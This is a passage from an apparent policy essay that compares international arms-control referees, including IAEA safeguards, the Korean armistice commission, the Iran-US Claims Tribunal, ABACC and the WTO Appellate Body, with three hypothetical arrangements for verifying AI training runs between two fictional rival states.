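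Russia claimed that the Secretariat had no right to assign blame, and Arvia could say the same of any referee. Recomputing the result would not answer that objection. If the original agreement explicitly gave the referee this power, the objection would be harder to defend than it was in The Hague, where the majority granted the power in the middle of a dispute. The clause should also stay in force until both states agree to end it, because Russia supported the joint mechanism in 2015 but was able to end it two years later by vetoing its renewal.

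## What happened when states rejected the findings of the nuclear inspectorate?

Russia objected that the OPCW had no right to assign blame. That objection is harder to make against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Statute has let its Board of Governors find states in breach since 1957. States have rejected the agency's findings anyway. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. By the end of 2021 they applied these checks, called safeguards, in 185 states, according to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (2023).

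### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the process down into steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, through the deputy in charge of safeguards.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply, and calls on it to put things right.
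4. The Board reports the case to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the whole UN.

The Statute doesn't define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew suspect this may be deliberate, because the cases have differed so much. The Board has sometimes spared a state that cleared up an anomaly quickly. The lack of a definition also leaves open how much freedom the Director General has to hold back an inspector's report.

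The technical staff's conclusions are much narrower. Most safeguards agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 30 defines the technical conclusion as a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a country's nuclear industry, with the limits of accuracy. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That difference is unremarkable if the measurements are accurate only to within 5 kg.

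Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons, even if it doesn't find that anybody diverted anything. The Board can therefore report a state that locks the inspectors out, because that makes verification impossible. But an honest state can also fail this test. Fisher and Mayhew give the example of nuclear facilities in a war zone, where inspectors may be unable to go.

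### The finding that no tribunal may review

INFCIRC/153 provides for arbitration when a state and the agency disagree about what their agreement means or how to apply it. The two sides form a three-member tribunal much as under Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, but they have only 30 days for each stage. The tribunal's decisions are binding.

However, paragraph 22 covers any such dispute "except a dispute with regard to a finding by the Board under paragraph 19" or an action the Board takes as a result of that finding. So arbitrators may not review the Board's most serious conclusion, that it can't rule out diversion. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the states that negotiated the text in the early 1970s debated this point and decided that arbitration should not weaken the agency's power to judge non-compliance. Neither the agency nor any state has ever used the clause.

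There is a good case for the exception, because without it a country that had diverted material could spend months in arbitration while it built a bomb. But paragraph 18 already deals with much of this danger by letting the Board demand urgent action "irrespective of whether procedures for the settlement of a dispute have been invoked." The exception also leaves the accused state with no independent judge of a finding that could lead to sanctions.

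If Arvia and Belmark copied the nuclear model in INFCIRC/153, Arvia could ask arbitrators what the agreement means by a training run, but it couldn't appeal the council's finding that it was unable to verify Arvia's compute, which is the appeal Arvia would most want. MIRI's two drafts leave appeals against a finding of breach open. A better clause for AI would keep the council's power to demand urgent action, such as a pause, and let a tribunal review the finding afterwards. The tribunal wouldn't need to check the arithmetic behind the finding, because another machine could repeat it.

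A rival that thinks the agency has been too lenient also can't bring a case under the arbitration clause, because the parties to a safeguards agreement are normally one state and the agency. Belmark could complain only as a member of the council.

Other parts of INFCIRC/153 would be worth copying. A state may object to particular inspectors, but if its repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. MIRI's drafts have no rule for a state that rejects every inspector. The agency must also be willing to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, and the information can stay there as long as it remains available to the agency. Cankaya's sealed room applies a similar principle to model weights.

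### North Korea, Iraq and Syria

By 2023 the agency had reported six states to the Security Council. The table follows Fisher and Mayhew's account:

| State | How the case came to light | What the government did | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Defeat in the first Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme | Had to disarm under inspections that the Council ordered | After the war |
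| Romania | A new government suspected that its predecessor had reprocessed a little plutonium in 1985 | Asked for a special inspection in 1992 | For information only |
| North Korea | Inspections in 1992 contradicted its declaration | Refused a special inspection | 1993 |
| Libya | Talks with the United States and Britain | Discussed giving up material and equipment | 2004, for information only |
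| Iran | Years of inspections and debate in the Board | Cooperated to varying degrees | 2006 |
| Syria | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 | Refused some inspections | 2011 |

North Korea comes closest to a failed one-step check. In 1992, plutonium samples contradicted the government's declaration. The agency asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits to declared facilities. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it in 1993. The agency had not demanded a special inspection anywhere else by the time Fisher and Mayhew wrote, and they call the procedure "profoundly politicised". States have been just as reluctant to use challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

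A sample from a declared plant can prove that the declaration is wrong, but it can't show where the missing material is. Similarly, a mismatch between two of Arvia's checkpoints would show that the record was false, but not where a secret run had taken place. According to an IAEA booklet on strengthened safeguards, experience in North Korea and elsewhere showed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more but binds only those that accept it.

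Iraq hid its weapons work in undeclared facilities on the same sites as declared ones, much as Arvia might hide a training run on its declared chips.

In 2002–03 the United States, a powerful accuser, set the inspectorate's findings aside. It maintained that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and invaded in March 2003. Cankaya cites these overconfident claims as a warning. A safeguards agreement does not protect an inspected state from a government that has decided not to believe a favourable result. Belmark could likewise reject a series of clean checks, perhaps by saying that the real training was happening somewhere else.

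In Syria, Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour before any inspector had seen it. The agency then spent about four years asking for access and trying to establish what the building had been. The Board referred Syria to the Security Council in 2011 because, as in the other cases, the agency couldn't verify that there had been no diversion. Inspectors can sometimes work out what a ruin used to be, but Syria could withhold access to other places, and nobody could measure the intact reactor anymore.

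### Iran up to June 2025

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA. When Iran didn't, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

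Iran and the agency kept talking in the meantime, and in August 2007 they agreed on a work plan to settle the open questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) says they essentially resolved most of these, but for several years the agency still had questions about "possible military dimensions". The Director General gave a final assessment in December 2015. That year's nuclear deal suspended the sanctions resolutions, but they came back into force in 2025.

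In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. The Director General reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had still not resolved questions about undeclared nuclear material. In a resolution on 12 June, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance and, separately, that the IAEA couldn't verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes both findings.

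Iran might have tried to take a dispute about its duty to cooperate to arbitration, but it could not contest the finding on diversion that way, because paragraph 22 excludes such findings. The Board postponed deciding when to report to the Security Council.

On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

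The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing started. The most dangerous part was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons designers typically want about 90%. The 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. When the agency lost access, its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this material, or about 98%. The agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the past output of its plants.

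### Iran after the attacks

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the Director General's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), inspectors had returned by November to many of the undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution, which asked for regular reports on the uranium, and on the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

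The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the new attacks.

In a letter to the agency that February, Iran said the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That explanation is plausible for a collapsed tunnel but much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, especially since Iran had admitted inspectors to many of them that autumn. For the undamaged facilities, Iran would have to rely on its fear of further attacks.

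The Board passed a resolution in June 2026 that called on Iran to declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to The Express Tribune (2026). On 9 September, almost 15 months after its finding against Iran, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the September resolution, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that such reports are mandatory because, under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance. But the Statute sets no deadline, so the Board can wait until a report is politically convenient. An AI agreement should include a deadline for such reports.

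Iran, Russia and China replied that the decision "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The Arms Control Association thought the Security Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can each veto a resolution. In October the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked the Council for immediate access to Iran's sites, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

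By late November, the agency still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. On 29 November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the agency could not demand access until it condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*.

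Even if Iran let the inspectors back in, they would struggle to establish what had happened, because the agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from one measurement to the next. Suppose they found only 400 kg of Iran's 441 kg of most highly enriched uranium. The missing 41 kg might lie under rubble, or Iran might have moved it to a secret plant. Iran could say the attacks had buried it, and nobody could easily disprove that.

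If bombs or hackers destroyed Arvia's archive of training records, Belmark would still have the hashes, but giving Arvia more time to answer a challenge wouldn't restore the data. Arvia would need encrypted backups in several places, which would also stop it from using an attack as an excuse to hide a violation.

### Information from members and the charge of bias

The agency sometimes learns about secret nuclear work from its members. In 2003 the United States and Britain told it about their talks with Libya, which revealed an undeclared enrichment programme and weapon design documents. Libya was already discussing removing its equipment, so the source of the information hardly mattered.

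Intelligence from member states is harder to use when the accused state denies everything. The government that supplied it may refuse to reveal its source, which leaves the accused state no way to challenge the evidence. Commercial satellite images avoid this problem because anyone can buy them. Early in 2026, the agency used them to spot regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

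A tip about a declared training run would be easier to handle than one about a secret data centre, which would require someone to visit the site. If Belmark's spies reported that Arvia had falsified step 413,642, Belmark could ask for that step to be recomputed. The result would confirm or refute the tip, and the spies could stay anonymous.

Iran's charge of bias is largely about information passing from the agency to Iran's adversaries. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from an Iranian outlet hostile to the agency, reports Tehran's view that the United States has access to the inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets. It also calls Grossi's reports biased. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Hezbollah's television channel, accuses the agency of issuing, before each round of attacks, unfounded warnings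 that the attackers then used as justification.

Israel attacked the day after the Board's resolution of June 2025, which gives this claim some support. But the timing can't show that the agency knew about the attack or wanted it, and a warning can be well founded even if somebody misuses it.

The agency can point to the confidentiality rule in INFCIRC/153, which forbids it to pass on what it learns, except to staff who need the information and, as far as necessary, to the Board. The rule offers limited reassurance because the United States has a seat on the Board. The agency's report of 4 June 2026 lists all 22 of Iran's declared facilities by name and area. It was marked "for official use only", but the Board made it public six days later.

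Grossi told the Board on the first day of the bombing in 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He cited resolutions by the agency's members that call any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter. Iran wants an explicit condemnation of the attacks. The four Western governments praised the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Because one of those governments had just bombed Iran, their praise was unlikely to change Iranian leaders' minds.

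An AI agency would face the same suspicion. It would have to know where Arvia's data centres were and how much power they used. Both of MIRI's drafts would allow military strikes in some circumstances, so Arvia would have good reason to ask who else could read the register. The agency could keep the coordinates from member states and give the council only its findings, but then Belmark would have to trust the agency's staff.

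### Whom did the measurements persuade?

Accused governments have rarely accepted the inspectors' findings on the strength of measurements alone. Romania's government reported a violation, but by the regime it had replaced. Libya was already negotiating with the United States and Britain. North Korea refused further inspection after its samples failed to match its declaration. Iran answered many of the agency's questions between 2007 and 2015, which suggests that technical work can settle points of detail over time, at least while the accused state has something to gain from cooperating.

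In 2026 Iran objected mainly to the attacks, the Board's motives and the legal basis for the report, rather than to the measurements. It would have had trouble disputing the 440.9 kg figure, which came largely from inspectors' checks on Iran's own declarations. In September its mission to the agency complained of another "political resolution".

Other states have been easier to persuade, but only up to a point. The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, any of which Russia or China could have vetoed. In September 2026 both voted against even reporting Iran. Although the agency's measurements were no less accurate than before, the two governments could now argue, as they could not in 2006, that Iran's accusers had bombed the sites the inspectors wanted to see.

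States can also accept a report but reject what others want to do about it. In November 2025, a statement by the Russian Federation (2025) cited the Director General's report in support of Russia's position, saying that it contained no request to the Board for a resolution or emergency action. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the agency's report of 13 November in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), similarly pointed out that the report doesn't prove that Iran diverted material to weapons. That is correct, and the Western governments could accept it too, because the Board only needs to find that the agency can't rule out diversion.

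An AI council could split in the same way over a recomputed checkpoint, even if all its members accepted that it didn't match.

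## How have rival states divided a referee's job among themselves?

Syria and Iran both rejected inspectorates that they did not control. Rival states have sometimes avoided that problem by sharing the referee's job. Each side has appointed some of the members, supplied some of the inspectors or reached its own verdict. One such body could inspect almost nothing from its first month onward. Another has decided hundreds of cases, most of them brought by Americans against Iran, even though the two countries have no diplomatic relations.

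### Two pairs of neutrals in Korea

*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) barred both sides from bringing extra troops or weapons into Korea. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four officers was to check that they complied. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its troops had not fought in Korea. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers in each of the commission's 20 inspection teams.

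The agreement had no rule for breaking a tie. The commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present, so either pair could stop it by staying away. Individual members of an inspection team could report separately, but their reports counted as "information only". The commission reported to a Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. That body could take no final action on a team's report until the neutrals had evaluated it, so a two-against-two split among the neutrals could leave the case unresolved.

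Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, describes how soon this happened. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed the North had secretly brought in jet fighters in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, and when the team eventually went, it found no such containers. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to find out whether the fighters there had arrived before the armistice, but the base commander refused. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

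Routine inspections were little better. At Manpo railway station, the teams checked about four trains a week, with two hours' notice, and could not see original documents. Their results always matched the North's declarations exactly. Arvia's declarations would also match Belmark's checks every time if Arvia could choose which segments Belmark checked.

From April 1954 the teams faced similar restrictions in the South. The UN Command suspended the inspections in its territory in June 1956, and the commission then withdrew its teams from both sides, ending the inspections after less than three years. Jonsson points out that the suspension itself broke the armistice, which could be amended only if both sides agreed. A year later the UN Command also dropped the ban on new weapons.

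### Nine judges for Iran and the United States

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague also gives the two sides equal numbers of judges, but it adds others whom neither government appoints. It was part of the settlement that freed the American embassy hostages in January 1981, and it decides mainly commercial claims. Each government appoints three judges, and those six choose three more from other countries. Most cases go by lot to a chamber of three judges, one appointed by each government and one from a third country. All nine judges hear disputes between the governments.

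If the six party-appointed judges can't agree on a third-country judge, an outside appointing authority chooses one. Under the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (1983), the authority normally sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side strikes out the people it objects to and ranks the rest. Mosk (1988) writes in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* that the chief justice of the Dutch Supreme Court was the appointing authority and sometimes had to choose the judge.

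An award needs a majority, so when the American and Iranian judges in a chamber disagree, one of them has to join the chairman to form one. Mosk, who had been one of the American-appointed judges, thought this often gave the chairman decisive power.

The American judges sometimes voted against American claimants and joined an award of $500 million to Iran. According to Mosk, the Iranian judges seldom joined awards against Iran, and generally did so only when the sum was far below the amount claimed. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal’s Jurisprudence* quotes a former assistant to an American judge, who wrote that no Iranian judge had ever voted to award damages to an American. Iranian judges often signed awards as "concurring and dissenting" without saying which part they accepted, so Mosk and the assistant may have interpreted the same signatures differently.

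Shafeiei (1983), an Iranian judge, did not sign several awards and accused colleagues of illegal acts. In September 1984, two Iranian-appointed judges assaulted the third-country judge Nils Mangard on the tribunal's steps, and work almost stopped for several months until replacements arrived. Iran has also tried to remove judges by the proper procedure, and Caplan, in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, reproduces the challenge it sent to the appointing authority against two third-country judges, one of them the tribunal's president.

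The tribunal survived all this partly because its rules leave governments little to gain by obstructing it. A judge who fails to act can be replaced through the procedure for challenges, and each government may name up to three stand-ins in advance. A judge who resigns continues to serve in any case whose merits he has already heard, so a government can't halt the case by having its judge resign. The two governments did not always understand the judges' independence in the same way. Mosk quotes an American official whose Iranian counterpart was surprised to learn that Washington could not withdraw its own judges.

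By late 2018 the tribunal had dealt with nearly all of its roughly 3,800 claims, many through settlements. *A Data Analysis* counts 145 final awards that American claimants won, at least in part, and 136 that they lost. Iran lost 49 of the 68 decisions in disputes between the two governments, but it stayed in the tribunal. It had received much of its frozen money under the settlement that created the tribunal, and it won around $1 billion in claims and counterclaims.

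The settlement also set aside $1 billion of Iranian assets to pay successful American claimants, so they didn't have to wait for Iran to obey each award. Iran was supposed to top up the fund whenever it fell below $500 million, but from the 1990s it failed to do so. A similar deposit would help Arvia and Belmark collect fines from each other, but it wouldn't help if the referee found that one of them had already trained a forbidden model. Most of the tribunal's cases were also about old debts and contracts, so a state could lose one without giving up a military advantage.

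### Commissions with no umpire

The United States and the Soviet Union managed their nuclear treaties without a neutral party. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where a commissioner from each side discussed complaints in private. It could decide something only if both sides agreed. This was enough to resolve several early misunderstandings. In 1973, for example, the United States asked about what looked like new missile silos. The Soviet Union replied that they were launch-control centres, and the Americans accepted this after gathering more information.

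The commission could not resolve the dispute over a radar that American satellites spotted in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

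Both sides agreed on where the radar was and which way it faced, but they disagreed about its purpose, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The United States formally called the radar a violation in 1985. The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987 but did not agree to dismantle it until September 1989. The next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had broken the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons, and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to one.

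The accusation was true, but settling it took a change of Soviet policy and six years, far longer than any training run lasts.

A consultative commission also depends on both sides attending. The New START treaty of 2010 had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia called off a meeting planned for Cairo in November 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

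### Neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina had rival nuclear programmes under military governments. In 1991, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear authorities and join ABACC for particular missions. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency.

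Argentina and Brazil each appoint two members of the commission that runs ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, so neither country can outvote the other. If one seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it. ABACC has operated for 35 years and has never faced a proven diversion to weapons, so nobody knows how well it would survive one. The two governments had also settled most of their quarrel before they created it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the same plants, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the results even if they suspect the neighbours of covering for each other.

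Secrecy has been a manageable problem. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design, and in 2004 it argued with international inspectors over how much they could see. They agreed that the inspectors could check the pipes while the centrifuges stayed mostly covered.

Cross-inspection would suit the parts of an AI check that nobody can repeat, such as watching the cables around a data centre. Arvia and Belmark would each send engineers to guard the network taps in the other country, so each side would have something to lose if it abused its access. But if only Arvia had large data centres, Belmark's engineers could spy without exposing Belmark to the same risk.

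### Data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not yet in force, but the organisation preparing for it in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of about 300 stations. They record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases. The organisation's data centre locates events and sends the raw data and its analysis to member states. The treaty leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the states.

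This means there is no vote in Vienna for anyone to block, and outsiders can correct a bad judgement. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used data from several countries to show that the event had happened under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. The United States dropped the accusation that November.

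The owner of a station can still withhold data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting within days. Russia said supplying the data was voluntary. Stations in other countries kept working, and silencing the nearest detectors can't hide an explosion big enough to shake the ground. A training run leaves no such traces abroad, so if Arvia cut off the network taps in its own data centre, Belmark would have no substitute.

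Once the treaty is in force, an Executive Council of 51 states will decide whether to send inspectors to the site of a suspected test, and approval will require 30 votes. The organisation has avoided deadlock partly because it has not yet had to make such a decision.

### An appeal court with no judges

A state can stop a referee without rejecting any ruling, as happened at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. WTO members had to accept its reports unless all of them, including the winner, agreed not to, so in practice no losing state could block a report.

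Appointments, by contrast, needed consensus, so any one member state could veto them. The United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. As the judges' terms ran out, too few were left in December 2019 to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. Since no judges were left to hear appeals and a case couldn't close while one was pending, a losing state could now avoid a final ruling by appealing.

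In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. The United States, which disabled the original, did not join, so the substitute does not cover US disputes.

### Three arrangements for AI

The arrangements in the table are hypothetical and untested. They combine rules from these institutions with the checking methods proposed for AI. Each arrangement gives the referee's five main jobs to different holders.

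| Job | Two states alone | Panel with a neutral chair | Data agency and council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitments | Each state keeps a full list | Both states and a registry in neutral Corland | Every member state |
| Choose the samples | Random numbers from both states, combined | The two states' numbers, with sealed copies in Corland | Random numbers from several members, combined |
| Run the check | Rival machines and a dispute game | Rival machines and a dispute game | Rival machines and a dispute game |
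| Make the technical finding | Engineers from both states, who may report jointly or separately | One engineer from each state and a neutral chair, by majority | Agency staff, who publish the results without naming a cause |
| Decide whether there was a breach | Each government for itself | Nine judges appointed as in The Hague, by majority | Council vote, without the accuser and the accused |

All three use the dispute game, so no vote can change the result of a calculation. The holders still have to choose what to check, explain any mismatch and decide what it means.

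Suppose Arvia and Belmark check claims without a third party, and Arvia secretly controls Belmark's machine. If the machine copies Arvia's declared result, the engineers will honestly report a false match in Arvia's favour. Cankaya's rule of withholding the expected answer makes this much harder. Belmark could also repeat old checks on a new machine, provided Arvia still has the data.

A refusal could be just as useful to Arvia, because it could in effect block a true finding. If Belmark reveals its secret number for the draw first, Arvia can work out which segments the draw has picked before it reveals its own number. If Arvia has falsified one of 10,000 segments and sees that it is among the 300 chosen, it can refuse to reveal its number and blame a technical fault. If the agreement then only called for a new draw of 300, Arvia would escape 97% of the time.

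Belmark could reduce this advantage by insisting that a refusal counts as a breach of the duty to cooperate and pauses the run. But without an umpire, the two governments might still argue for years about whether the fault was genuine, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Belmark would at least have its own copy of the evidence and could decide how to respond.

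**Panel with a neutral chair.** The registry in Corland removes the advantage of refusing to reveal a number. After the last checkpoint hash arrives, both states commit to their numbers and then leave sealed copies with the registry. If Arvia won't reveal its number, the registry opens the copy. A corrupt registrar who showed the copies to one state early would achieve little, because neither state could change its number or the training record by then. A registrar who refused to open the copies could let Arvia benefit from withholding its number again, so the states should leave copies in two countries.

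Suppose the panel's chair secretly works for Belmark, and the dispute game has shown that one of Arvia's operations was wrong. The cause was a faulty chip, but the chair and Belmark's engineer can outvote Arvia's engineer and rule out a hardware fault. The panel's finding about the cause would then be false, although the game's result about the arithmetic would still be correct.

Having nine judges provides some protection, because even if all three of Belmark's judges vote for Belmark, it still needs two of the three neutral ones. If Belmark has a 10% chance of controlling each neutral judge, independently of the others, its chance of controlling at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. That protection is lost if Belmark controls the appointing authority and the two sides can't agree on neutrals, because the authority could then fill all three seats. Letting each side strike names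 from a list helps, but under the rules in The Hague the authority may use its own discretion if nobody can be chosen from the list. Arvia and Belmark would do better to agree on the judges before the agreement takes effect.

If Arvia's engineer walks out, a stand-in named in advance can take the seat within days, so the walkout only causes a delay. A missing chair is more serious because the tribunal's rules give the two sides' appointees 30 days to agree on a chair, and the appointing authority another 60 before either side may ask for a new authority. Those 90 days would take up almost all of Arvia's 93-day run. The states therefore need a stand-in for the chair too, which the rules in The Hague also allow.

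**Data agency and council.** Suppose Belmark controls the agency's staff, who announce a mismatch when the two machines' results matched. If each machine signs its result and both states receive a copy, Arvia can publish the two signatures for any member state to check, and the false finding would last a few hours. Belmark would be more dangerous if it controlled the council, which could call an accidental chip error a breach. The published data would show that the evidence was weak, as the seismic records did in 1997, but couldn't cancel the council's vote.

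Refusal could take the same form as at the WTO. If the agency's director serves a fixed term and every member must agree on a successor, Arvia can wait for the term to end and then veto each candidate. Without a director, the agency might be unable to approve staff or start a check, which would block every true finding. If the director stays in office until a successor arrives, a veto only keeps the present director, whom Arvia may like even less. The machines should also send their results straight to the states, so that a vacancy can't delay them.

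The right arrangement for two rivals depends partly on which failure they fear more. Great powers would probably find the first arrangement easiest to accept, since neither could lose a vote, but a guilty state could leave a true accusation unresolved for years. The panel is much better at reaching a decision, but the rivals would have to trust a few neutrals. The agency's data would be hard to falsify, but its council could divide along the same lines as the Security Council.

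None of the three protects Belmark if Arvia co-opts a guard, who then lets it send hashes from a different building. Cross-inspection offers some defence, because Belmark can post its own engineers at the taps. But if those engineers report a cut cable and Arvia says the engineers cut it, no machine can check either account by repeating the observation.
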